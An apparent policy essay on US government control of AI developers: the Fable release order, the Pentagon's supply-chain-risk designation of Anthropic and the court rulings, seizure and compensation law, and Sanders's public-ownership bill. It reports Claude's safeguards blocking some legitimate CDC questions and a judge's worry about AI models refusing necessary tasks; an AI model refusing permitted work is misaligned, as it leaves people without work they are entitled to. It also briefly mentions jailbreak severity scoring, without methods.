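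The treatment of OpenAI's next model partly supports this reading. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved, and The Next Web (2026) reports that officials approved each customer individually. So a rival's powerful model also faced restrictions, but OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic could have avoided the order by agreeing to the earlier request.

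There is also some evidence of hostility to Anthropic in particular. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. That doesn't show that he played any part in the Commerce Department's decision, but a published standard would have made it easier to test whether hostility influenced it.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer offered it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation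 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Early access alone might not have prevented the dispute over Fable. Anthropic says that the US government and others had together spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards before its release. But there was no agreement about which test results would justify keeping a model off the market.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A government could build a model-based rule on this scale and apply it to every developer, but it should be wary of letting companies write the test that determines when the government can stop them.

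Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and open process. OpenAI cooperated with the government over GPT-5.6 but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Their positions may not be far apart, since OpenAI objected to the government approving individual customers, and a law could instead set one test for the model.

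### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and then to improve itself rapidly until it was superintelligent. He thought the first country to reach that point would have a decisive military advantage, so he predicted that the US government would have some form of national project by 2027 or 2028.

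He thought the leading developers and cloud companies might join through defence contracts or a joint venture, rather than officials simply buying the developers, and that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought that only the government could keep Chinese spies out, and that elected leaders, not a company's chief executive, should command such a powerful weapon. A comfortable lead over China would also give the researchers time to deal with safety problems before going further.

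Keeping out spies requires security at every developer, and elected leaders do not need to own a private company to forbid it to use or sell a weapon. The race with China is the part of Aschenbrenner's case that most directly supports a merger, because a merger would combine the developers' computing power and researchers in a single effort.

That could be a large advantage. Suppose five developers have equal computing power, and a merged project uses all of it for one training run. If the computation needed to reach a given standard halves every eight months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for training costs, the extra computing power is worth this much progress in methods:

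8 × log2(5) ≈ 19 months

Merging might slow research down, since fewer teams would be trying different ideas. If the halving then took twelve months instead of eight, the project would still keep its advantage for more than four and a half years. But developers also use computing power to serve customers, and a national project would probably have to keep doing that. If it could only double the largest run, it would gain eight months and lose them within two years. A merger therefore makes more sense if the race will be short, as Aschenbrenner expects, than if it will last for decades.

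Official proposals have been more cautious. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The companies would stay in private hands but receive long-term contracts and a DX rating, the highest defence priority, for their supplies.

Triolo quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. S. 2938, a Senate bill with similar wording, would have officials prepare such options in case superintelligence seemed likely. Triolo reads Blackburn's draft as contingency planning. That seems right, because asking officials to study nationalisation doesn't commit Congress to it.

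In March 2026, Altman said a government project might have been better, but that he didn't know. His remark carries some weight because he runs one of the companies such a project would absorb. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Futurism, thought Altman didn't want the government to take over the companies, at least for the moment. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, predicted nationalisation if Silicon Valley took people's office jobs and refused to help the military. His forecast is about public anger and gives no reason to think a national project would work.

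### Why governments may prefer to steer

Like Convergence Analysis, Triolo expects Washington to increase its control step by step. It would begin with reports and tests, then require permission for some training runs and releases. Later it might direct some of the developers' computing power and have them do classified work in secure facilities. The companies would come to resemble defence contractors, with a duty to put the government first in a crisis. A takeover would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a disaster changed the politics.

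He gives practical reasons. The developers are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals, chip purchases and consumer products, and a sudden takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that courts couldn't answer quickly. These obstacles make seizure unlikely in ordinary times, but they don't show that a national project would be a mistake.

Triolo lists four events that could push Washington towards more control of AI. A model could cross a widely recognised danger threshold, officials could learn of a major advance too late, the armed forces could become dependent on AI, or China could make a breakthrough. In most of these cases, the government would have reason to control several developers. Military dependence is the most likely to justify a special arrangement with one company.

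Steering causes its own problems when officials improvise. In the case of the United States, Triolo mainly worries that developers will have too much freedom until a crisis forces the government to act hastily and with doubtful legal authority. The Fable order looks like a small example of this.

### How China steers its developers

China hasn't put all its AI developers into one state project. Triolo explains that the Communist Party's official policy is to support both the public and the private economy, and a 2025 law on private business reaffirmed this. Officials can influence a developer through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, party channels and informal instructions. They also have state-owned companies build large computing centres, which gives them a say in who gets computing power. Triolo calls this arrangement an "exoskeleton" around the industry.

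Beijing has good reason not to nationalise its AI developers. They need ambitious engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a nationalised company that lost its best researchers could fall behind however many chips the state gave it. Even official guidance can slow a company down. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the training ran into technical problems.

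It is less clear how closely the developers work with the Chinese military. Triolo finds no evidence of deep involvement, but an American official alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the armed forces and would continue to. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make DeepSeek part of a national project, since a private company can do a great deal of military work, as Lockheed Martin does.

China's approach weakens the argument that America must merge its developers to keep up. But Beijing could change course. Triolo thinks it might take over a developer that became indispensable and resisted instructions, or act after a serious accident, during a war over Taiwan, or if companies moved too much of their computing abroad. Perhaps the most important trigger, in his view, would be American developers crossing a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies whose interests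 differed from the state's. An American national project meant to beat China could therefore help push China into starting its own.

Smaller American measures can also work against their purpose. Triolo expects the Fable order to strengthen the Chinese belief that American developers are part of the national security system, and to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive to foreign customers. A bank in Jakarta that lost access to Fable for 18 days has reason to keep a Chinese model on its own computers, where the US government can't switch it off.

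## Can a government lawfully single out one AI company?

The Fable order was the second time in 2026 that the US government acted against Anthropic alone. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude. American law lets the government treat one company differently from its rivals, but officials need legal authority for what they do. They also can't punish a company without a trial, retaliate against it for criticising them, or take its property without paying.

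### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than those for the public and allowed more uses, including offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

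In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to deal with. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept those limits.

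Hegseth held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Joel Thayer defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he worries that commanders can't plan around a tool when its supplier keeps control over lawful uses of it.

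Much depends on how far one trusts the law to set the limits. If Amodei is right that the law has gaps, "all lawful uses" includes some forms of surveillance that Congress might have banned if it had foreseen them. Hegseth could fairly reply that Congress should fill those gaps, and that a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for legislation. Neither argument explains why the government needed to do more than stop buying Claude.

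### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lin's order of 26 March, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, gives examples of how broad these bans were. The National Endowment for the Arts couldn't have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude couldn't have been a defence contractor.

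On 3 March, Hegseth made the label official under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him keep a risky supplier out of national security computer systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude risky suppliers and subcontractors. Challenges under the 2018 Act go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

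On 2 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, signed the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Why two courts reached different results

Lin suspended all the measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term, which is the opposite of secretly tampering with its product.

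The Pentagon's technical case had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the summer, the Pentagon's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

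The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the Fifth Amendment by not giving Anthropic a chance to answer the claims first. The Pentagon had also skipped other required steps, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to buy from another company.

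The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 Act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority therefore decided that the supplier didn't need a hostile motive. It was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and might train it to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

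Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 Act also required malice. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the Act requires, but considered the error harmless.

The two courts disagreed about speech. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it said in public. The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin was judging the measures together, including the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only an exclusion from defence work. A military that wants unrestricted AI has an obvious reason to stop using Claude itself, whatever Anthropic says in public, but no such reason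 to stop an arts agency from using it.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

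The dispute was still unresolved at the start of December. The Pentagon says it no longer uses any Anthropic products, and it can keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

### Which of the government's reasons were about Anthropic?

The Pentagon gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic, and most would apply to other suppliers.

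| The Pentagon's reason | Would it apply to another supplier? |
|---|---|
| AI models are opaque, and a new version could hide a fault | Yes, to every developer |
| The supplier forbids some lawful uses | Yes, to any supplier with similar terms |
| Claude refused some requests from a health agency | Yes, to any model with safeguards that block legitimate work |
| An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation | No |
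| Anthropic argued its case in the press | No |

The first reason came up repeatedly when the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a good reason to test every supplier's models, but it doesn't justify excluding only one supplier.

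The second reason is the Pentagon's strongest. It applies equally to any rival with the same terms as Anthropic, so the natural remedy is a rule for all suppliers. Hegseth had already made such a rule in January, when he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Under that rule, the Pentagon could deny work to a supplier that refused the language without calling it a saboteur.

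Even that rule might not give the Pentagon what it wants. Developers can't predict everything their models will do, so a developer can accept the clause and still deliver a model that refuses an order. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this kind of trouble with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards blocked some of the agency's questions. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

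The incident with the executive does concern Anthropic specifically, but it is weak evidence. According to the Pentagon, someone at Anthropic questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to another contractor. The record doesn't show whether the concern was ethical or whether the person doubted that Claude could do the job. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

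The Pentagon's lawyers argued in court that cancelling a contract wasn't enough, because Claude could still reach the military inside another contractor's software. Lin noted that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned this concern and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The concern is still legitimate, and it would justify keeping Claude out of those products, but not forbidding their makers to use Claude for anything else.

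Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the label, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security. This goes a little too far, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that dependence is one of the better reasons for wanting control of the supplier. But if Hegseth feared sabotage, it would have made little sense to force the company he suspected to build more software.

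### Retaliation for speech

A company that claims retaliation must show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

Suppose two developers refuse the same clause, one in a private letter and the other in a newspaper. The Pentagon is enforcing a contract policy if it drops both, but it is probably retaliating if it drops only the one that went to the newspaper. In the real dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns, so the courts had no such comparison and had to work out the motive from what officials said and when.

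The evidence of retaliation seems strong for the government-wide ban and the boycott, but it is weaker for the narrow exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". Anthropic's two limits had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a high security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

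This matters for public ownership too, because AI developers' leaders often speak publicly about how governments should use AI. If a president took over one company soon after its chief executive had criticised him, the owners would make the same argument as Anthropic, and each of the president's hostile posts would be evidence for them.

### Laws that name one company

The Constitution also forbids Congress from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three government employees whom Congress considered subversive. The ban applies to legislatures, so it would be little help against an order like Hegseth's, but it would matter if Congress passed a law nationalising Anthropic by name.

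Naming someone isn't enough to make a law a bill of attainder. The law must also punish, and courts look at three things to decide whether it does:

- whether the measure resembles traditional punishments, such as imprisonment, banishment or the confiscation of property
- whether it reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment
- whether Congress meant to punish

*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) is the leading case. After resigning, Richard Nixon made an agreement with the head of the General Services Administration, which looks after government property, that would have let him destroy his White House tapes. To preserve evidence and history, Congress passed a law ordering the agency to keep the tapes and his papers. Nixon objected that the law applied to no other president. The Supreme Court replied that he was "a legitimate class of one", because earlier presidents'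 papers were already safe in libraries and only his were in danger.

In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using anything made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, and Congress feared the Russian government could use that access. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that the ban protected government networks and wasn't a punishment. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else in America.

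In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that the law was a bill of attainder, partly because ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling. The Supreme Court considered only free speech when it upheld the law in January 2025. It relied on the amount of data TikTok held on its 170 million American users and on China's power over ByteDance. It also said that a law aimed at a different company would need its own analysis.

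In each case, Congress could point to a particular danger that came from something about the target, and it chose a measure that addressed that danger. But Kaspersky and TikTok lost largely because of their ties to hostile governments. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so Congress would have to point to a danger that came from something else about them.

Congress might pass a law that gives Anthropic's models to a federal agency because they are good at hacking. If OpenAI and Google have models that are just as good at it, the same reason applies to them, and a court would wonder why Congress left them out. The court might uphold the law anyway, since Congress may deal with a problem one piece at a time. But the omission would look worse if the law's sponsors had spent months attacking Anthropic's politics.

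Suppose foreign spies had copied Anthropic's weights twice and the company had refused to fix the weakness. A law putting its security under federal supervision would look much more like the one in Nixon's case. Congress could avoid most of the argument about singling out one company by covering any developer that had suffered two such thefts, even if only Anthropic had. The TikTok law used both methods, naming TikTok and letting the president apply the same rules to other apps that foreign adversaries control.

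### A class of one

Equal protection, the constitutional rule that governments must treat like cases alike, also protects a single person or company. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), Grace Olech had asked her village to connect her home to the water supply, and the village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of her land, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". Anyone bringing such a claim must show that officials deliberately treated them differently from others in the same situation, without a rational basis.

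An AI developer could make this argument against an order like the one against Fable 5 if a rival was selling an equally capable model. It would probably lose, because a court would accept almost any sensible distinction between the two, such as that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards and nobody had yet bypassed the other's.

The argument is even weaker in disputes over contracts. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that government employees can't bring class-of-one claims, because managers have to make individual judgements about staff. Several lower courts have applied the same reasoning to contractors. A company that complains only of unequal treatment therefore has a much weaker case than one that can show retaliation.

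### Could a president seize the developers?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. Harry Truman feared the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed on and ran the mills for the government.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the steel mills. No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it hadn't followed the Act's procedure, which it called too slow. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

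Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to presidential power. Under it, a president's authority is strongest when acting with Congress's permission, weakest when acting against its wishes, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who seized Anthropic today would probably have authority at or near its weakest, since Congress has let the Defense Production Act's seizure power lapse.

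Truman's order would have failed even if it had treated all companies alike, because he lacked the authority to issue it. A president who seized every frontier developer at once would have the same problem.

Anthropic also relied on *Youngstown* in its California case, arguing that Trump had no authority to ban it from every agency. Lin rejected only this claim outright. She thought Anthropic's passing mention of some purchasing laws was not enough to prove that the president had clearly exceeded his powers. Presidents have some say over what their own agencies buy, and it is much harder to show that they have abused that power than that they have seized a steel mill without permission.

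### What would the government have to pay?

Congress can authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes for public use, normally the market value on the day of the taking. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies without paying their owners would therefore fail in court as long as the companies had any value.

Compensation covers more than buildings and equipment. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for the customers it lost. The Court later ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The government would probably have to pay for model weights and research methods, even if it only copied them.

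A listed company's share price is public but can change a lot in a day. Anthropic's issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the price investors paid in November's share sale and $1.5 trillion when trading opened. By the close they were worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including promised shares. The final bill would probably fall between the two closing figures, because some holders of promised shares would still have to pay for them.

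OpenAI has no public share price, so the table uses an assumed value equal to Anthropic's, including promised shares. The table values Alphabet at $4 trillion, a level the company first reached in January 2026. The last column adds 30% because a buyer that needs the owners' consent usually has to pay more than the market price.

| Purchase | At market value | With a 30% premium |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, issued shares only | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
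| Anthropic, including promised shares | $1.8 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $3.6 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet | $7.6 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

The US government spends about $7 trillion a year. If it borrowed $1.8 trillion at 4.5% to buy Anthropic, it would pay $81 billion a year in interest, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest pace. Taking only Google DeepMind would cost much less than buying Alphabet, but a court would have to value a business that has no share price and depends on the rest of Google.

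The government would get a valuable asset for its money, so the price wouldn't all be a cost to taxpayers. But investors pay this much because they expect Anthropic to grow quickly and make large profits. A government that bought the company to slow it down would be paying for profits it meant to prevent. Safety rules that reduced those profits would usually require no compensation, unless they went so far that a court treated them as a taking.

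Officials also couldn't count on blacklisting a company and then buying it cheaply, because courts generally try to ignore changes in value that the government's own plan has caused.

A government may owe shareholders little or nothing when it takes over a bankrupt company. Starr International, a large shareholder in AIG, sued over the stake that the government took in the 2008 rescue. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the stake, but awarded Starr nothing because its shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court dismissed the claim two years later, ruling that it belonged to AIG. Schneier and Sanders's plan to wait until the developers fail would avoid most of the cost in the table.

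### How European law differs

The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets officials single out individual companies, but they have to start from criteria published in advance. The European Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if, among other things, it has a market value of at least €75 billion and a service with 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company can argue that it is an exception, as ByteDance did unsuccessfully in 2024.

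EU law doesn't favour private ownership over public, but it restricts subsidies to state-owned companies. EU judges have also struck down many golden shares for discouraging investors from other countries. Compensation can be lower than in America. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), shipbuilders and aircraft makers that Britain had nationalised in 1977 complained that they had received far too little. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and still covers Britain, ruled that a state may pay less than full market value when it nationalises an industry in the public interest.

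## Is there a general case for public ownership that covers AI companies?

A government that takes over one AI company has to explain why it left the company's rivals alone. It could avoid that problem by taking a stake in all of them, for reasons unrelated to any one company's behavior. Supporters of public shares usually argue that AI companies made their money from knowledge that belongs to everyone, that people should have a say in companies with great power over them, or that the public will need income from capital if people lose their wages to AI. These arguments are older than modern AI and may not apply only to AI.

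Senator Bernie Sanders drew on all of them in June 2026, when he introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies.

### Wealth built on common knowledge

Developers trained their models on centuries of books, songs, journalism and computer code, much of it without permission or payment. Sanders concludes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the wealth from these models must benefit humanity. He compares this knowledge to oil, which Norway and Alaska have used to build public funds.

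The political economist Gar Alperovitz and the policy researcher Lew Daly made a broader version of this argument in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They drew on the economist Robert Solow's finding that American output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to better methods and the rest to extra capital. Alperovitz and Daly reasoned that most of today's income depends on knowledge left by earlier generations, so nobody can claim to have earned everything the market pays them.

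That argument applies to nearly every company. A supermarket depends on refrigeration and the barcode, and a drug company depends on two centuries of chemistry. Sanders could reply that AI developers copied the actual books, whereas a drug company only uses what chemists learned. But most recent books belong to their authors or publishers, so the copying is mainly a reason to pay them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Nobody owns very old works such as *Hamlet*, and printing them doesn't oblige a publisher to give the public half its shares.

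Oil is an awkward comparison too. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The US government doesn't own the world's literature, much of which comes from other countries. And unlike a barrel of oil, which Norway can sell only once, a poem isn't used up when a model learns from it.

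It is also unclear how much the companies would owe. Every developer could train on much the same internet, so that shared knowledge can't explain why investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars and some other developers at almost nothing. The difference comes from things like chips, good researchers and luck. Alperovitz and Daly would presumably answer that the researchers learned their mathematics from earlier generations, which seems right but is equally true of researchers at a drug company.

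### A say for the people affected

Sanders also objects that a handful of billionaires could decide AI's future "with virtually no democratic input". The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it is also the right way to govern a firm.

Dahl wanted employees to govern their companies because they are subject to managers' authority. But AI developers have few employees for their size, and the people with most reason to complain may be translators and programmers whose work the models now do. Many of them live abroad, and a translator in Manila would have no say if the US Treasury owned the shares.

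This argument applies to any company with enough power, whatever it makes. It could also cover Walmart, which employs about 1.6 million Americans, and Visa and Mastercard, which can shut a shop out of most card payments. Someone who thinks frontier AI will give its owners far more power than that could set a threshold high enough to exclude Walmart. But that threshold would also exclude a warehouse-robot maker with $250 million in sales, and Sanders's bill covers such a company.

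Nor does having a say require shares, since a law on safety tests would give voters some say over every developer.

### Income to replace wages

The British economist James Meade, who shared the 1977 Nobel prize, worried in the 1960s that automation could send nearly all of a country's output to a few property owners. He had long favoured a "social dividend", an equal payment to every citizen. In his later work, he proposed that the state own about half of the country's capital and use the income to help fund the dividend, while private managers continued to run the companies.

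Meade wanted the state to receive the income from industry without managing it, which he called "topsy-turvy nationalisation". When Attlee's government nationalised coal and the railways, it took over the management but went into debt to compensate the owners, so interest absorbed much of what the industries earned. A government that borrowed to buy Anthropic at its market price would have the same problem, because the company is making a loss and has no profit to cover the interest. To pay a social dividend soon, the state has to get the shares cheaply or for nothing.

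Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentioned giving everyone a capital account as another possibility.

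Even if Amodei is right about wages, AI companies may not be the ones the public should own. Suppose an insurer replaces a thousand claims handlers with Claude. It saves $60 million a year in wages and pays Anthropic $5 million. The other $55 million goes to the insurer's shareholders, or to its customers if competition forces premiums down. A public fund that owned half of Anthropic would get at most half of the profit on $5 million. To replace the lost wages, it would also need shares in insurers, banks and shops, which is closer to Meade's idea.

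There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on AI companies. Their shares should be worth most if AI replaces most workers. They may be worth little if it doesn't, but then people will still have their wages. The fund would therefore work like insurance, but only if the developers can keep their prices up. If free open-weight models do the claims handlers' work, the jobs disappear and the fund earns almost nothing.

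### Why a socialist might welcome the wider conclusion

None of these arguments is a reason to own only AI companies. A socialist can reply that the public or the workers should own a large part of other big companies too. In 2019, while running for president, Sanders proposed that every listed company, and every other company with at least $100 million in revenue, give its workers 2% of its shares each year until they owned 20%. For a socialist, AI is a good place to start because the fortunes are new and many voters already distrust the companies.

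This view is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to defend public or worker shareholding in general, including its effect on investment. Sweden came closest to testing it. In 1976 the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to union-controlled funds. After fierce opposition from business owners, the Social Democrats introduced a much weaker version in 1984, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s. Nobody has tried the full plan, so there is little evidence of how it would have worked.

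Someone who supports public ownership of AI companies but doesn't want the public to own half of every supermarket needs a reason specific to AI. The best one is probably the number of jobs AI could replace, but this is still a forecast.

### What Sanders's bill would do

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, AI models or advanced robots. A model counts if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The revenue threshold is low for this industry, since Anthropic now takes in $200 million in little more than a day. The bill would also cover Nvidia, though the argument about copied books hardly applies to a company that designs chips.

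Each company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of its equity. Half as many new shares would not be enough, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains:

| Existing shares | New shares for the fund | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 ÷ 150 = 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 ÷ 200 = 50% |

The old owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

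Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business within 90 days, and the fund would take half of it. That would be very fast for Alphabet or Microsoft, since large corporate break-ups usually take a year or more.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would choose them from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, and the Senate would have to confirm them. They would include people with experience of AI, public investment funds and privacy, as well as representatives of labour and of public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

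The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many representatives to each board as those shares allow. Their instructions are to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency. The representatives could pursue these goals even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

The bill gives the fund half of every class of share. Read literally, it would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The founders' 50.1% of ordinary votes would fall to about 25%, and the fund would have exactly half. It could block any ordinary resolution but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Neither the fund nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the trust's directors without the other, so a disagreement might leave board seats empty.

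Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would also have to give the fund a new share for every share it later issued to investors or employees. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and has 200 shares, 100 of them in the fund. It needs $50 billion for data centres. Without the matching rule, it could sell 50 shares at $1 billion each, and nobody would lose anything. With the rule, investors know that every share they buy creates another for the fund, so they pay only $0.75 billion per share. The company has to sell about 67 shares and give the fund another 67. The original private owners' 100 shares fall in value from $100 billion to $75 billion.

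A company would therefore have good reason to borrow instead of selling shares. Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than it has on hand, so extra debt would make it more likely to fail. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing company.

The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, probably because the government must compensate owners for property it takes but not for taxes it collects. Courts may not accept the label. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that the measure could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026).

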